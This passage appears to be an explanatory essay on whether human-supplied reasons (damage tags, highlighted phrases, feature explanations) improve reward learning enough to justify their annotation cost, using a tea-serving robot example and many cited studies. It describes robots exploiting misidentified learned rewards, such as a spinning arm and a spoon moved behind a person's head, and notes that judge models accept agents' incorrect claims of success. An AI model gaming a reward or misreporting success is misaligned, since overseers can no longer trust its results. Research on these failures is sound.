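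*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a finding that ratings of different qualities of machine-written text are less correlated when annotators rate each quality in a separate task, but that this costs more because they have more tasks to do. Lower correlation suggests less leakage, though it doesn't prove that the ratings are more accurate. For the tea robot, one person could compare photographs of the rooms before and after each run without knowing how long it took. That person wouldn't have waited for the tea, so irritation at a slow run couldn't affect their judgment of the rooms.

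Giving annotators definitions and examples is cheaper, but it isn't enough on its own. Hosking and colleagues' annotators had a definition of every error and an example of the confusion they fell into. Every group had these instructions, so it isn't clear how much they helped. Hosking and colleagues suggest training annotators and giving them more examples, but didn't test this.

An "unsure" option helps only when people know they are unsure. In Basu and colleagues' simulations, letting users answer "I don't know" helped a little, but simulated users know when they are unsure. Johansson and colleagues' participants, however, were as certain about choices they hadn't made as about those they had.

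Using several annotators works well if their errors are independent. The table below applies three schemes to the 200 disapprovals, assuming everyone is wrong a tenth of the time.

| Scheme | Judgments needed | Side effects found, of 40 | False tags | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person tags every run | 200 | 36 | 16 | 31% |
| Three people tag every run and the majority decides | 600 | 38.9 | 4.5 | 10% |
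| One person tags every run and a second rechecks the side-effect tags | 252 | 32.4 | 1.6 | 5% |

Rechecking only the side-effect tags removes most of the false ones and adds about a quarter to the work, but it also loses a few real side effects. Voting finds nearly all the real side effects but triples the work.

Neither scheme helps much if the same thing misleads every annotator. Hosking and colleagues combined four annotators' answers for each text in their first experiment and used a similar setup in the second, yet assertive wording still hid most of the errors. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, either here or with Safe RLHF's separate labels.

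A developer can also estimate how often each annotator confuses one category with another, usually from runs that several people have tagged. If the developer knows that a tenth of the runs in each category are mistagged, the 52 side-effect tags imply (52 − 0.1 × 200) / 0.8 = 40 real side effects. This corrects the total but doesn't identify the 16 false tags. An estimate based on disagreements also misses errors that all the annotators share. To find those, the developer would need some runs with known faults, such as a slow run already checked for damage. None of the studies of wrong reasons described above tested such a correction.

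Wu's experiments with reward models suggest that errors have a larger effect when they are concentrated in unclear cases. Swapping a random 30 percent of the verdicts in the training data changed which answer a small reward model preferred in about 20 percent of test pairs. When Wu instead swapped the same number of verdicts on pairs whose answers were hardest to tell apart, the figure was 40 percent. These were errors in bare verdicts rather than tags, but people probably also make more tagging errors in unclear cases.

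### When a bare verdict teaches the wrong cause

When people give no reason, the reward model has to infer one, and it can still infer the wrong one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this without human error by calculating the verdicts from a known reward. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

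| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the training data for the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated with slightly better runs. The reward model rewarded it, so the robot folded its arm and spun. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that were irrelevant to the true reward, performance improved greatly. They suggest asking people which features matter, where possible. This is a strong argument for reason labels, since the reward model had failed to learn the right features from tens of thousands of perfect verdicts.

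In the feeding task, a trainer could have named the right feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, and the robot could still have learned the wrong behavior. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reduce the signed difference between their positions. That difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant features did not help.

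When Tien and colleagues reversed a tenth of the verdicts at random, the robots performed much worse, but the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. The same thing happened when a simulated user skipped pairs in which both runs were poor.

Random leakage is probably the smaller of the two problems. If a tenth of tags are wrong in each direction, the difference the damage model has to detect shrinks to 80 percent of its true size. The developer then needs about 1.6 times as many labels (1/0.8²), and somewhat more if side effects are rare. That is well below the factor of 5.3 for untagged verdicts at a correlation of 0.9, provided the damage model doesn't take lateness as an input.

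Leakage that increases with the delay is more serious because collecting more tags doesn't correct it. A developer can detect it by testing the learned penalty on slow runs that did no damage. If the penalty rises with the length of those runs, some of the owner's impatience has leaked into it.

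## Reasons or more verdicts for the same money

A trainer who stops to give reasons judges fewer runs in the same time. Suppose a bare verdict costs c, in seconds or money, and a reason adds d. A budget B then buys B/c bare verdicts or B/(c + d) verdicts with reasons. If a verdict with a reason is worth v bare ones to the learning algorithm, reasons pay only when

v > 1 + d/c

The cost c includes the time it takes to watch the run. If the tea robot's owner spends 60 seconds watching and pressing a button, and 6 more choosing a tag, a tagged verdict has to be worth more than 1.1 bare ones. If she gives reasons only when she disapproves, and she disapproves of a share q of the runs, the threshold falls to 1 + q·d/c, with v averaged over all runs. One-time costs raise the threshold. Dai and colleagues had to write guides and test their annotators before collecting any labels, and a small project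 can't spread such costs over many verdicts.

Some of the earlier experiments give values for the formula. Guan and colleagues' marks made each verdict take 19 percent longer, so the threshold is 1.19. In simulation, the marks cut the feedback needed by about 35 percent in two of the games, so v is about 1.5 there. Basu and colleagues' feature question doubles the number of answers, so its threshold is about 2 if both answers take equally long. The robot-arm study measured workload, not time, and the mushroom study had too few people to distinguish a small d from zero.

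### Highlighted phrases in movie reviews

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed people as they judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that supported their judgment. Any of the hundreds of words in a review could explain the verdict, and a learning algorithm needs many examples to work out which ones do. The researchers call this the credit assignment problem, which is another name for attribution, and they saw highlights as a shortcut to solving it.

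To use a highlight, their program makes a copy of the review with the highlighted phrase deleted. If x stands for the words in a positive review, x′ for the words in the copy and w for the classifier's weights, training adds the condition

w·x − w·x′ ≥ µ

The classifier is penalized unless it is less sure about the copy than about the original by at least a margin µ. This condition applies only to the highlighted words, and the classifier learns about the rest from the verdict as usual. This is safer than Peng and colleagues' swap, which treats whatever a person leaves out as irrelevant. If the tea robot's owner failed to notice a scratch, this method wouldn't teach the robot that scratches don't matter.

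Two paid students and two of the researchers did the timed work, with 50 reviews for each task.

| Annotator | Verdict only (minutes per kilobyte of text) | Verdict and highlights | Ratio, 1 + d/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 0.252 | 0.399 | 1.6 |
| Second student | 0.112 | 0.505 | 4.5 |
| First researcher | 0.150 | 0.288 | 1.9 |
| Second researcher | 0.422 | 1.010 | 2.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four people, although they marked 5 to 11 phrases per review on average. Zaidan and colleagues explain that anyone who judges a review has already found the evidence and only has to mark it. The second student reached verdicts faster than anyone else, so the same marking increased that student's time by a much larger proportion.

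The accuracy figures come from a test on 200 other reviews.

| Training reviews | No highlights | Highlights on half | Highlights on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

If highlighting doubles the time per review, 800 highlighted reviews cost as much as 1,600 bare verdicts, and the classifier trained on the highlighted reviews did slightly better (89.3 against 88.5 percent). Highlighting only half of the 800 looks like a better bargain, because it costs as much as 1,200 bare verdicts and the classifier still reached 89.2 percent. At the second student's pace, though, even that costs as much as 2,200 bare verdicts, more than the largest set in the experiment.

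These equal-cost comparisons are only suggestive. A gap of 0.8 points on 200 reviews amounts to fewer than two reviews, and Zaidan and colleagues tested significance for equal numbers of reviews, not equal time. A fifth person, also one of the researchers, supplied all the highlights used in training, so the times and the accuracies don't come from the same annotators.

The table also suggests that v rises as the data set grows. Doubling the number of bare reviews from 800 to 1,600 added 1.6 points, while highlighting reasons in 400 of the first 800 added 2.3. Reasons can still add new information after additional verdicts have stopped helping much. Zaidan and colleagues also suggest asking for reasons only in the rarer categories, where data are scarcest. For a household robot, those categories would usually be the side effects.

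### The same hours spent three ways

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared models at equal annotation time. They first had 178 online workers annotate 200 short movie reviews in three ways. Giving a verdict took 141 seconds on average, highlighting the words behind an existing verdict took 110, and doing both took 263. The threshold is therefore 1.87 (263/141), close to the earlier doubling. Unlike Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, these workers saved no time by doing both at once.

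The researchers then started from 1,000 labeled reviews and added as much labeling as each time budget allowed. In 48 hours, they could add 1,229 verdicts, or 657 verdicts with highlights. They could also use the time to highlight the original 1,000 reviews. During training, the program estimated how strongly each word affected the model's answer and penalized any difference between those estimates and the highlights.

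The table shows accuracy on held-out reviews from the training source, then on a harder test that used reviews from another source. In the harder test, people had edited reviews to change their meaning, and a model got credit for a review only if it judged the original and every edited version correctly.

| Extra time | Same source: verdicts | Same source: highlights | Same source: both | Edited reviews: verdicts | Edited reviews: highlights | Edited reviews: both |
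|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 30 minutes | 90.9% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 68.7% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| 5 hours | 91.6% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 92.4% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 92.7% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

After 48 hours, models trained on bare verdicts scored 0.3 points higher on familiar reviews, while those trained on verdicts with highlights scored 1.6 points higher on edited ones. Joshi and colleagues trained each model three times, and the standard deviations on the edited reviews were 1.5 and 1.1 points, so neither kind of feedback was clearly better value.

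Joshi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that highlights are a better use of time than verdicts when a model has to handle unfamiliar data. They say that, on average, 30 minutes of highlighting did about as well as 24 hours of the alternatives. But 30 minutes is only enough time to highlight 16 reviews. On the edited reviews, those 16 raised the score from 71.8 to 72.2 percent, while 24 hours of verdicts left it unchanged. The standard deviations at the smaller budgets were as high as 17 points, so these results are weak evidence. The highlight-only results for 24 and 48 hours are also identical, and 48 hours is enough time to highlight more reviews than there were.

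The benefit was clearer when highlights covered the whole training set and time was not limited. With one of the better training methods, highlights left accuracy on the training source almost unchanged (94.2 percent without them, 94.1 with them). They raised it from 92.1 to 94.6 percent on restaurant reviews, from 89.8 to 95.5 on long movie reviews, and from 73.9 to 81.5 on the edited-review test. Testing only on data from the training source would have missed these gains.

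### Attributes that made a reward model worse

Reasons can also lower accuracy, as Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*. They used about 5,000 AI-generated images, each rated by nine people on how well it satisfied its prompt for a given use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The overall score was the average of these ratings. AI models, not people, produced the finer labels. Eight of these labels described the image, for instance whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny, and four measured how well it matched the objects, actions, attributes and relations in the prompt.

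Their reward model for the finer labels worked in two stages. The first stage predicted the attribute scores from a numerical summary of the image and prompt. The second stage combined those scores into one overall rating:

image and prompt → attribute scores → overall rating

The second stage was a simple linear combination of the attribute scores, with no other input. A competing model predicted the overall rating directly from the same summary.

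The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better, even when both models had learned from the same number of images. In the break-even formula, v was below 1, so the attribute labels wouldn't have been worth collecting even if they were free. The gap was even wider at equal cost, because Collins and colleagues assumed that each attribute takes as long to judge as the overall score.

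The assumption that each attribute takes as long to judge as an overall comparison was too pessimistic. In a later test, people compared pairs of images, and an overall comparison took 52.7 seconds on average. Comparing the images on distortion took 56.1 seconds, but the other seven attributes took between 12.8 and 24.1 seconds each. Asking for all eight on top of the overall judgment would take about 4.5 times as long as the overall judgment alone, instead of 9 times. Some questions yielded little information for the time they took. Annotators spent an average of 12.8 seconds on which image was funnier, and answered "unsure" 98.6 percent of the time.

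Collins and colleagues offer four possible causes. The overall score averaged ratings that people had made with different uses in mind. The AI attribute scores may not match what people see, the two-stage model may be too simple, or the attributes may have nothing to add. The later test is relevant to the first cause because it asked for fresh judgments. People compared the newly generated images that each reward model scored highest. They preferred the direct model's image 25.6 percent of the time and the attribute model's 24.9 percent, and were unsure the rest of the time. The direct model was better at predicting the old ratings, but it didn't select better pictures.

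To test whether the choice of attributes mattered, the researchers replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule. The rule labeled an image good or bad by checking, in order, whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A two-stage model trained on those three attributes now beat the direct model. Adding the other five attributes helped little or not at all. When the model had only attributes that the rule ignored, its accuracy dropped sharply.

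Fine-grained labels helped when the designers knew what the verdicts depended on, which real developers rarely know. The two-stage design makes a wrong guess especially harmful, because an attribute missing from the list can't affect the overall rating. Zaidan and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues instead added highlights to ordinary training, so their models could still learn from the rest of the text. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on the highlighted phrases alone, it did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. People's reasons cover only part of the information in a verdict, so it seems safer to add reasons to verdicts than to replace verdicts with them.

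### Paying for attribution instead of accuracy

All three studies measured how well a model predicts an overall judgment. A developer who wants a side-effect penalty needs correct attribution, which can improve while accuracy stays the same. Anyone who estimated v from a test score could therefore wrongly conclude that reasons weren't worth buying.

For attribution, the variance inflation factor gives a rough value of v. A clean damage tag removes the inflation, provided that the damage model takes only damage as an input, so a tagged verdict is worth about 1/(1 − r²) bare ones, where r is the correlation between lateness and damage. It pays when

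1/(1 − r²) > 1 + d/c

or, rearranged, when r² > d/(c + d). If the tag is wrong a tenth of the time in each direction, its value falls to 0.64/(1 − r²). The table applies this to measured costs.

| Reason and its measured cost | 1 + d/c | Pays above this correlation, clean tags | Pays above this correlation, a tenth wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked objects in a game (Guan and colleagues) | 1.19 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
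| Highlights (Joshi and colleagues) | 1.87 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Highlights, second student (Zaidan and colleagues) | 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

If lateness and damage correlate at 0.9 in the tea robot's house, reasons are worth buying in five of the six cases, even at costs where they only broke even on accuracy. If the correlation is 0.5, only the cheapest kind is worth buying, and only when people make almost no mistakes. The costs come from games and movie reviews, so the thresholds are more useful for showing what matters than for predicting results with robots. The calculation also assumes that wrong tags are random, so it doesn't cover leakage that grows with the delay.

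A direct test would need runs that have one fault without the other, such as quick runs that break things. The nearest equivalent is the set of edited reviews in Joshi and colleagues' experiment, since each edit changes the meaning but leaves much of the text unchanged. A similar test for side effects could have one group of trainers spend an hour giving bare verdicts and another spend an hour giving tagged ones, then compare the two resulting reward models on quick, destructive runs.

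### How few explanations could be enough

In theory, reasons can be worth far more than any of these ratios. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a learner that classifies items one at a time and backs up each answer with a similar item it has seen before. In the paper's example, the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher answers that it is a fish and names a feature that distinguishes it from a horse, "lives in water". When the learner is right, the teacher gives no feedback.

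The result rests on three assumptions. First, the items fall into m groups, unknown to the learner, and all items in a group have the same label. Second, any two groups with different labels differ on some single yes-or-no feature. Third, the teacher always names a feature that every item in the new item's group has and no item in the other item's group has.

Under these assumptions, the learner makes at most m² mistakes, however many features there are. It keeps a list of rules, and every mistake adds one condition to the list, either by starting a new rule or by narrowing an old one. The list never has more than one rule per group. An existing rule gains a condition only when an item from another group wrongly fits it, after which nothing from that group fits it, so no rule has more than m conditions. The list therefore has at most m rules of at most m conditions each, which limits the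 mistakes to m². If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is k·m.

If the tea robot's runs fall into five such groups, the owner would have to give at most 25 explanations, whether the robot records ten features or ten million. In an illustrative run on 101 animals with 21 features, a program chose the distinguishing features at random, and the learner made 14 mistakes before it had classified everything correctly.

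*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example in which reasons teach a learner far more than labels do. Each item has an infinite list of yes-or-no features, one of which determines the label. A learner that receives reasons can answer "no" until its first mistake, when the teacher's explanation names the deciding feature, and it never errs again. If the learner receives only labels, someone who chooses the items to cause errors can force a mistake every time, so no finite number of labels can replace that one explanation. The example is about as favorable to reasons as it could be, because a single explanation reveals the whole rule for labeling items.

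Real teachers make errors, and Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proved limits for imperfect teachers that still don't depend on the number of features. Bar Oz and colleagues found that the price of those errors can be high. If a learner makes at most M mistakes with a perfect teacher, and the teacher gives wrong feedback k times, their general method makes at most

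(k + 1)·M + k

mistakes. With M = 10 and k = 5, that is 65, and for the hardest problems no method can guarantee fewer than 53. Each piece of wrong feedback can cost about as many mistakes as the whole task did with a perfect teacher. Learning from labels alone has no such multiplication, since the extra mistakes grow roughly in line with the number of wrong labels. The hardest problems are artificial, built so that M explanations together reveal the answer and any smaller number reveals nothing. In the original setting with m groups, a known method limits the added mistakes to roughly m for each wrong answer. Still, a method that relies heavily on reasons can be more fragile than one that doesn't.

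These limits are on the number of mistakes, not on time. One NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) was mainly concerned that the method seems to shift all the work of building the model to the user. Finding a feature that separates one whole group of runs from another may take some thought, and the time spent thinking is part of d.

The same gap limits the simulation in *Active Learning++* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020). Its simulated annotator labeled people as earning more or less than $50,000 and ranked the features by how much each contributed to the answer. The program used the rankings to choose its next question and reached a set level of accuracy after an average of 11.8 questions, compared with 25.9 without rankings. That makes v about 2.2, so adding a ranking saves time if it takes less than 1.2 times as long as the label. Ghai and colleagues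 didn't time any people, but ranking a person's age, education, occupation and other details probably takes longer than choosing between two income brackets.

### Cheaper sources of reasons

The other way to get past the threshold is to lower d, for example by giving a reason once for the whole task. Joshi and colleagues replaced individual highlights with a ready-made dictionary of 170,000 positive and negative words and phrases, and marked every match in the training reviews. With the training method described above, the dictionary did about as well as people's highlights. Accuracy was 94.1 percent with the dictionary and 94.6 percent with highlights on restaurant reviews, 95.8 and 95.5 on long movie reviews, and 83.5 and 81.5 on the edited ones. The dictionary did less well on tests of specific language skills. For the tea robot, the equivalent would be telling the damage model once that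 damage depends on what the robot touched and not on how long it took. That costs almost nothing, but the developer still wouldn't know which fault the owner had in mind on a particular run.

A program can also write a separate reason for each example. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification (2010)* reported that automatic highlights "rather unexpectedly" helped a movie-review classifier as much as human ones.

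The potential saving is much larger for computer-use agents, whose runs take a long time to read. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 1,019 runs and tag the errors in the failed ones, with senior reviewers settling disagreements. The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run. The researchers then assembled nearly 100,000 further judgments with written reasoning, without new human annotation. At 47 minutes each, these would have taken people about 78,000 hours. Two small judge models trained on this collection came closest to the accuracy of the most reliable commercial models, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

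After a human annotator has read a run of up to 100 steps, choosing an error tag probably adds very little to the 47 minutes, although Sun and colleagues don't report that time separately. If it takes one minute, d/c is about 0.02, so a tag is worth its cost even if it adds very little information.

But a model's reasons depend on its verdicts, because a judge that accepts a failed run won't explain why it failed. The 27 judge models that Sun and colleagues tested tended to accept agents' incorrect claims of success. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge was right less than 70 percent of the time and the average judge 52 percent.

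The tags in this benchmark also lack the information a side-effect penalty needs, because they describe how the agent went wrong, not what it damaged. They sort errors into reasoning and planning, action, perception, and memory, and 86 percent of failed runs had reasoning and planning errors. Annotators tagged only failed runs, so an agent that finished its task but deleted an unrelated file along the way could get a lower score for matching the user's intent, but no tag.

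If a model supplies reasons for free but picks the wrong fault with probability e in each direction, its tag beats a bare verdict for attribution only when (1 − 2e)² > 1 − r². At a correlation of r = 0.9, the model can be wrong up to 28 percent of the time. At 0.5, the limit is about 7 percent. On the runs that Lù and colleagues constructed, the best judge failed to identify about three quarters of the side effects as side effects.
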